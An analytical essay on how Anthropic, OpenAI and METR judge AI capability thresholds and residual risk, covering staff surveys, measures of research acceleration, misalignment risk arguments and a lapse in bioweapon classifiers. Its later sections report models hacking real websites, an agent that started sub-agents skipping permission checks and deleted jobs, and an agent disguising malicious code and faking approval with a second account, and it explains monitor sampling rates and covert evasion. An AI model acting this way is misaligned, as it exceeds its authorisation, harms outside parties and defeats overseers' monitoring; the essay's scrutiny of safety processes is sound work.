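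In the same document, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. The model did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex at reproducing real changes to OpenAI's code, and slightly worse at diagnosing 20 problems that had each held up an OpenAI project for at least a day. The argument is mainly that a model no better than one already ruled out must also be below the threshold. It works only if the earlier finding was right and the tests are still hard enough to show an improvement.

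### How Anthropic ruled out automated AI research in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had largely run out of such tests by the time it assessed Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

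Anthropic had two sets of research tasks for ruling out that a model could replace a researcher. In the first, Opus 4.6 passed the thresholds on most tasks, often by a wide margin. For example, it made a program that trains a small language model run 34 times faster, while the expert solution made it run 4 times faster. It failed only a few of the harder items, such as the complex half of a task to build a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. The second set was meant to be easy enough that a model that did badly on it could not replace a researcher. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out the capability, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling it out.

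Anthropic had a similar difficulty with the next threshold for biological weapons, but there it could rely on trials with people. In one, experts with PhDs used Opus 4.6 to write protocols for a difficult virology task. The protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18, and Anthropic treated an average above 1.8 as evidence that the model was below the threshold. The cutoff had been 4.5 in earlier rounds. Anthropic lowered it after further analysis and expert advice, which made the capability easier to rule out, though the Opus 4.6 result exceeded both cutoffs. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but called the finding "less clear" than it would like.

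For AI research, Anthropic had no controlled trial and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. The three-month window allowed for the possibility that Anthropic's current scaffolds were holding the model back. Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure jobs because earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

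Eleven of the 16 answered that replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five, several of whom had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their view, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. After these conversations, Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

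Staff comments supported a cautious version of this result. Respondents said the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. Several also thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and that it could sometimes finish a week-long task in less than a day with some guidance. Respondents' estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Separately, Anthropic looked at how its staff used the model and found many real tasks that it had failed but a new researcher would have found straightforward.

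Anthropic did not set in advance a number of answers that would rule the threshold in or out. It said only that it would expect many staff, across most or all areas of its research, to say yes if a model had crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO weighed the survey and the comments and concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same unanimous result as sixteen who put it at 1%. The policy required safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below a threshold. An employee who saw a 45% chance that the model would soon cross the threshold would have given the company a good reason not to rule the capability out, but that answer would have counted as a vote for ruling it out. The survey's main question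 was therefore closer to requiring safeguards only if the capability had been shown.

Anthropic called this finding "more tenuous than for any previous model", said it was in a "gray zone", and expected that models could well cross the threshold in the near future. On 10 February, it wrote that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had also made the finding matter less. When it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 the same day. The required security was already in place, so Anthropic did most of what the policy would have required if the company had not ruled out the capability. A mistaken finding would therefore have misinformed the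 public about what the model could do, but the safeguards would probably have been much the same.

In the first part of his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3, but he was alarmed that it had relied on a staff survey once its tests had stopped working. In the second part, he predicted that the process would not reliably get the right answer for the next major model. He also thought every other company's system was worse.

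### METR's review of the evidence

Later in February, Anthropic used the same survey to support a broader claim. In its first Risk Report under the new version of its policy, it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field was "very low". METR examined this part of the report with access to some non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published on 8 May, agrees that the risk was very low but finds that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

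METR's most serious objections to the survey were that its main question had no option below "<50% chance", so the answers were compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%, and that staff might not be able to judge the matter accurately. METR's own randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers had made it sceptical of how people assess AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted that staff who had not used a model much could estimate the most it might achieve with better elicitation.

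METR considered the small sample and two possible sources of bias to be minor problems. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was a main input on whether to rule the threshold in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which might have led people to understate the model's capabilities. Anthropic had also followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk, and employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no reason to think that the pressure had been strong. But the follow-up could only move the result towards lower risk, since nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misread the question.

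METR also found an error in the count. Anthropic had written in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But it disclosed to METR that one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question, and that it had taken this person to be "clearly answering something different". METR classed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR suggested that an accurate summary would be that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. Anthropic was expected to correct the report, so METR prepared a second version of its review without this criticism, but recommended reading the original.

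One changed answer out of 16 would not have altered the conclusion. A bigger problem was what Anthropic inferred from the survey, which asked about replacing an entry-level researcher completely. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically without doing that. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, research could accelerate enormously even with people still choosing its direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

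METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It was persuaded largely by other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That public use came after the release, so Anthropic could not have relied on it when making its decision. It is good evidence that Anthropic reached the right answer, but not that a staff survey is a safe way to reach one. A company also cannot count on such evidence for its next model, which might cross the threshold.

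The review also covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by the time it appeared Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. For future surveys, METR recommended asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either offering an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents choose any percentage. It also suggested tracking signs that might appear earlier, such as how quickly algorithms were becoming more efficient.

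## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

Deciding whether a numerical threshold has been crossed can still require judgment. Such a threshold seems to avoid the weaknesses of a staff survey, because the company can compare how fast its models are improving with a figure fixed in advance. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains such a figure, and in 2026 both Anthropic and METR tried to work out whether the company had reached it. Their measurements were so close to that figure that the answer depended on choices the threshold does not specify.

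The threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Deciding whether the pace of progress had doubled was much harder.

### What doubling the pace means

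In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each bring a threefold gain in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace of progress raises the yearly gain to 81-fold. At *k* times the ordinary pace, the yearly gain is 9^*k*, which is about 17-fold at 1.3 times the ordinary pace and 729-fold at 3 times.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity, which is an input to progress, does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) examines this difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a researcher at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

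Researchers improve the algorithms, while the computing power used for training grows separately. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, the remaining 27-fold of an 81-fold gain in one year must come from better algorithms. That equals three years of progress at the ordinary rate of threefold a year, so algorithms must improve three times as fast as usual. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.

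Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so they cannot triple the pace of discovery by working three times as fast. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If computing power for experiments follows its usual trend, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. The table applies this model to Anthropic's example.

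| Researchers' productivity | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from computing power | Combined gain | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Doubled | 4.7× | 3× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Nine times ordinary | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |

On these assumptions, a company whose researchers became twice as productive would speed up AI progress by about 20%. The nine in the last row depends heavily on the equal weighting. With a labour weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a fivefold rise in productivity would be enough, while with a weight of 0.3, researchers would need to become almost 40 times as productive.

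Cotra adds that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the faster pace. She suggests that Anthropic's researchers might now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to vote on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. Cotra thinks the two figures agree surprisingly well. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Two rough numbers can also agree by chance.

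### The choices behind the measurement

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the pace. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

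Any such figure requires choosing an earlier period for comparison. The policy has two baselines. One is Anthropic's fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI, and the other is the pace it would now expect without that help, which nobody can observe. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The figure could also understate the acceleration if AI was already helping significantly in 2025, because the earlier rate would then be too high to serve as a baseline.

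People repeating the result can easily overlook its baseline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compared the current pace with that of "a year ago", and Cotra compared it with the previous twelve months, whereas METR's baseline was a 19-month period.

The evaluator must also decide how to measure progress. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks and was designed by the research group Epoch AI. It rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

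The assumption matters so much because an index of this kind has no natural unit, so the statistician has to decide whether ten points at the top represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Anthropic's 81-fold example avoids this problem by counting computing power and efficiency, but the policy's test is progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", which need not rise evenly with either.

The same model can look quite different on two measures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares Claude Mythos 5 with Model 2, an unreleased model covered in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, which Mowshowitz puts at about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for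 internal work and did not give it the usual range of general skills. The substitution test may be more relevant to a threshold about automated research, but the policy concerns capabilities as a whole.

The result also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with the first Mythos model and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

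A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph with several other trend lines. One that fits quite well has a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The jump helps bring the average pace over the whole year up towards double, but on this reading Anthropic's current pace is clearly below the threshold. The policy specifies how long the baseline must last but not how long the doubled pace must last, so Anthropic has to decide whether a jump counts.

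Anthropic must then judge how much of the increase comes from AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this estimate subjective, with substantial uncertainty. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus.

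Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic could still have met its threshold, because the policy requires that the total pace has doubled and that it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of that. A company could meet both requirements with a factor of 1.7 from AI and the rest from hiring. "Plausible" is also a low standard of proof, so uncertainty about the cause makes the threshold easier to meet, but uncertainty about the pace does not.

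Finally, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the policy to apply, so it does not have to wait until it has measured one. This is sensible because benchmark scores record the results of research that people and models have already finished. By the time a faster trend is clear, the company may have been working at the new pace for months. Anthropic admitted in its share prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

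The policy sets no date by which the expected doubling must arrive. Anyone who thinks that AI will one day automate research expects the pace of progress to double eventually, so the word "expect" is useful only once Anthropic has decided how far ahead to look and how confident it needs to be. Informed people also disagreed widely about the near future. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Less than three months before METR published its findings, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model-based forecasts put the chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November at less than 4%. After reading METR's findings, all of these forecasters thought that in 2027 a company's AI researchers would probably be able to outperform the best human team working without AI, even with no human help.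 A company that asked these people in August whether to "expect" a doubling would have received a different answer in November.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic had only recently rewritten the threshold it was applying. The current policy took effect on 8 July, and the August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. The report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and came out a month later, on 14 August, which is the longest gap the policy allows.

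Coverage that day, such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), drew attention to the unreleased model. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reported the finding on acceleration. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production software, and AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that other causes explained the 2025 speed-up, but it thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

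The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

In Anthropic's example, a pace of 1.97 means a yearly gain of 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a pace of 2. None of the methods in METR's assessment could reliably distinguish the two, since even its narrowest published interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

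Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, on 26 October. Zinner traced how one passage in it changed over the next two weeks. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and the company now wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) also noted new text on AI safety in the amended filing.

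METR published its findings three days later. It thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from them were low. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold, which METR called an "early warning threshold", is supposed to be crossed before the danger becomes acute.

METR's broader assessment covered another three months of progress and found a pace of about double. Cotra read it alongside the policy and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She had not seen the unredacted evidence, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Sam McCandlish, who as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people at the company who decide such questions, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. But he wrote that it was "hard to say exactly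 how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. It said in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and promised to publish more soon on the overall acceleration. The next day, it amended the prospectus again, disclosing that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

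### How both November statements can be true

The system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about the company's rate of progress, including progress it has not yet made. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's current models show progress at 1.8 times the old pace, and that early training results lead it to expect 2.2 times once its next two models are ready. No current model has demonstrated a doubling, but the policy lets Anthropic count the threshold as met because it expects one. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

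The change between the two amendments may have been equally small. A company that says it "may imminently" reach a doubling already thinks one is possible, and needs only somewhat more confidence to expect it. Anthropic did not cite any new measurement from the eight days between the amendments. METR's findings appeared during that time, but Anthropic already had the underlying data and did not disclose whether the findings changed its judgment.

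The determination is evidence against the simple suspicion that a developer will always judge itself to be just below the threshold. Anthropic could have waited for more data, citing its central estimate of less than 2 or the view of most of the relevant researchers that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Instead it used the part of the clause that allowed an earlier finding. But it did so in a prospectus, where a company can face liability for omitting a risk it knows about, so it had a reason to disclose the finding apart from its safety policy.

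Mowshowitz had predicted in August that companies would apply their thresholds according to their sense of the danger more than the wording. He expected a developer to change or ignore a threshold if its model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it was technically below. He wanted companies to honour thresholds as written, because they can easily find reasons for an exception when they are in a hurry to release a model. Anthropic's finding can be read as following either the wording or the company's own sense of the danger, because the wording allowed a finding based only on what Anthropic expected and let Anthropic decide what that was.

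### What the determination changed

Anthropic announced no pause, delay or new safeguard with the finding. It wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and still assessing the underlying data, and that further reports would follow. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy itself requires little. Next to the threshold, Anthropic lists several plans: ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, logs of all critical AI development that AI searches for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testers who find more ways round its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. According to a footnote, this list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Many of the plans come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public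 targets and not "hard commitments". Anthropic was already working towards these goals before it decided that the threshold had been crossed.

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding at this threshold. A developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not significantly increase their chances of causing a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It should make a similar argument about its employees, including the chief executive, and show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone, and says it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

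Two firmer commitments depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed this threshold. Since the determination rests on future models, Anthropic could hold that the company has met the threshold but that none of its current models is highly capable. It would then not yet have to obtain an external review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. The second commitment, to delay development if necessary when Anthropic has a clear lead, also covers a model that it "will imminently develop", so a finding about future models could help to trigger it.

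In November, Anthropic could declare the threshold met and carry on with its existing plans, so the finding is limited evidence of the company's willingness to make one that would disrupt them. Under its policy before February 2026, crossing a threshold could have required safeguards that Anthropic did not have and might not have been able to build.

Anthropic must publish its next Risk Report by mid-February 2027. In it, the company must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic will also have to decide whether any of the models the report covers is highly capable.

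## Judging that risk is adequately mitigated

Once a company has found a dangerous capability in a model, or failed to rule one out, it applies safeguards and then has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough for it to train, use or release the model. OpenAI, for example, concluded that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

### Four wordings of the standard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The word "sufficiently" lets the company stop before the risk is as small as possible, and the framework does not specify how small is small enough. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to meet the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, instead requires residual risk to be within "acceptable levels" after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". This implies a limit on the remaining risk,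 however much the safeguards have reduced it, but the framework gives neither the limit nor the size of the margin.

Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" about each threat. For misaligned AI, the argument should be that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. This standard covers both the quality of the evidence ("strong") and the size of the risk ("substantially"). For its own decisions, Anthropic asks whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits".

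The same model could pass under one wording and fail under another. Suppose a model would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year without safeguards, and the best safeguards anyone can build reduce this to 1 in 1,000. If a company's framework requires it to sufficiently minimize the risk, the company could conclude that it has, since it can do no more. If the framework requires the risk to be at an acceptable level, and that level is 1 in 10,000, the company would have to hold the model back. If the framework requires the risk to be justified, the company might still find that it is if it expects the model to help cure common diseases.

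### An estimate and a value choice

All four wordings merge the question of how large the residual risk is with the question of how much risk is tolerable. Better evidence can improve the estimate of residual risk, but testing the model cannot settle how much is tolerable, because that is a choice about how much danger people should bear and what they should get in return.

Assessors commonly break the estimate into three factors:

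expected harm = probability that the harmful event occurs × harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

Suppose two assessors study the same model. They agree that each year there is a 2% chance that someone will use it in an attack that would kill 100,000 people without safeguards, and that the safeguards would stop 95% of such attacks. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, and the expected harm is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths a year.

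One assessor would accept a yearly chance of up to 1 in 500 and approves the release, while the other would accept no more than 1 in 10,000 and rejects it. The table shows their verdicts for safeguards of different strengths.

| Attacks the safeguards stop | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Verdict with a limit of 1 in 500 | Verdict with a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 250 | Reject | Reject |
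| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | Approve | Reject |
| 99.5% | 1 in 10,000 | Approve | Approve |

The two would still disagree even if further tests confirmed every number. If their company's framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both verdicts comply with it. Similarly, outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's framework whether GPT-6 Astra's refusal of 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests was enough, or whether 85% would have been.

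### How Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report applies this decomposition to misalignment. The threat is that an AI system with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight routes, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying the model's own weights to outside computers.

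Mowshowitz goes through the argument's numbered claims. Anthropic divides misalignment into forms it knows about and severe forms it does not. It then divides the unknown forms into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in narrow conditions. The table shows how the claims fill in the three factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Harm if it occurs | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
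|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Assessed together with harm | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic also claims that its eight routes cover the threat well enough and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

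Most of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Much of the evidence that severe misalignment is rare is that Anthropic has not seen any, which is weak evidence if a model can hide its misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false. The three factors would then no longer be separate, because a model that could hide its goals during testing could probably also evade the monitors meant to limit the harm.

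Anthropic's tests found that its models were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. But in the same report, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally let models' written reasoning influence their rewards in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5. A model rewarded in this way could learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring, though it found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

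The claim that safeguards would probably catch misbehaviour also involves probabilities. Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, that many of these attempts would happen where it monitors, and that it would notice at least one. If a monitor checks a random share *s* of actions and recognises every bad one, its chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is:

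1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, gives the sampling rates. One monitor checks 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, so it would have a 95% chance of catching a model within 11 attempts at a bad action. For other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, the rate is 0.2%, so the same chance would require about 1,500 attempts. Real monitors miss some of the bad actions they check, so the true numbers are higher. A separate monitor checks all the output from the most common agents when they use extended reasoning, which makes Anthropic's argument much stronger for those agents.

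Anthropic's record is mixed. Mowshowitz points out that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. In another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that could skip permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

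### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's first practice report on this threat, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic reached almost the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label "very low" was broad enough to cover what the company judged to be an increase in risk.

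In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The main one, according to rud.is, involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had deliberately given models internet access, with Mythos 5's normal safeguards removed. It ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and in ten runs models acted against real targets without authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

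In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the Risk Report on 14 August.

The company wrote that, despite these incidents, its claims "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because it was less certain. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the draft with access to internal Slack channels and documents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model's review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

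Raising the rating was reasonable even if every claim remained plausible. The incidents did not cause a catastrophe, but they showed that capable models would attack outsiders without being asked. This should reduce confidence in an argument that relies heavily on not having seen severe misalignment. But the size of the adjustment was a matter of judgment, because the numbered claims did not determine it.

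Mowshowitz thinks the claims never supported "very low". Total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so if the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", the total must be at least "low". He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He also notes that the labels have no strict definitions. He and Anthropic disagree partly about the evidence, because he finds several of the claims weak, but without definitions nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is about what the labels mean.

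### What rating would stop a deployment

Anthropic's policy does not require a halt at any risk rating. It requires the company to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. If Anthropic determines that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is "high", it can still go ahead on the grounds that its models add relatively little risk. It must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', analyse the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

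A "high" rating would therefore require Anthropic to give a fuller explanation, and perhaps to get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the rating alone would not require it to stop. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It also promises to delay if necessary when it has a clear lead, but does not specify a rating at which it would do so.

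Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that after the August rating, Anthropic planned to keep its most capable model internal but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test. The benefits it listed included its alignment research, its support for some safety legislation, and Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. Mowshowitz saw some merit in several of these but thought Anthropic could not judge the matter objectively. Someone who accepted every listed benefit would still have to decide how much risk those benefits justified.

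### The filter that was off for eleven months

The same Risk Report corrected an earlier judgment about biological weapons. Anthropic uses models called classifiers to screen conversations and block those that could help someone make such a weapon. They are a central part of the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025. From that month until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models.

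The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations, so Anthropic had no record of what the classifiers would have caught, and nobody reviewed it.

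In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low". Anthropic now says that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and that the February rating should have been "low".

In the decomposition, the mistake affected the fraction of harm that safeguards do not prevent. In an example with invented figures, the classifiers stop 95% of dangerous attempts wherever they run. If 1% of attempts come through an unfiltered platform, the overall fraction not prevented rises only from 5% to about 6%. If attackers discover the gap and make half their attempts there, it rises to more than 52%. An average measured only on the filtered traffic would stay at 5% in both cases.

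After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming (authorised attempts to make the model misbehave), and 62 from other users. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. A handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but staff found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects serious help with a weapon to take sustained interaction.

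This is reassuring, but the review was weakest where an attacker's questions would have been easiest to mistake for legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The 30 transcripts sampled from the group of 378 were harmless, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the whole group could still contain up to about 35 harmful ones. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some dangerous conversations.

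Even if nobody exploited the gap, the February rating rested on a false belief about where the safeguards were running. Improving the classifiers or Anthropic's tests of the model's biological knowledge would not have corrected that belief. Anthropic concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The company found a second problem on the same platforms in April, after an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use other models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning about it.

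### The missing limit on acceptable risk

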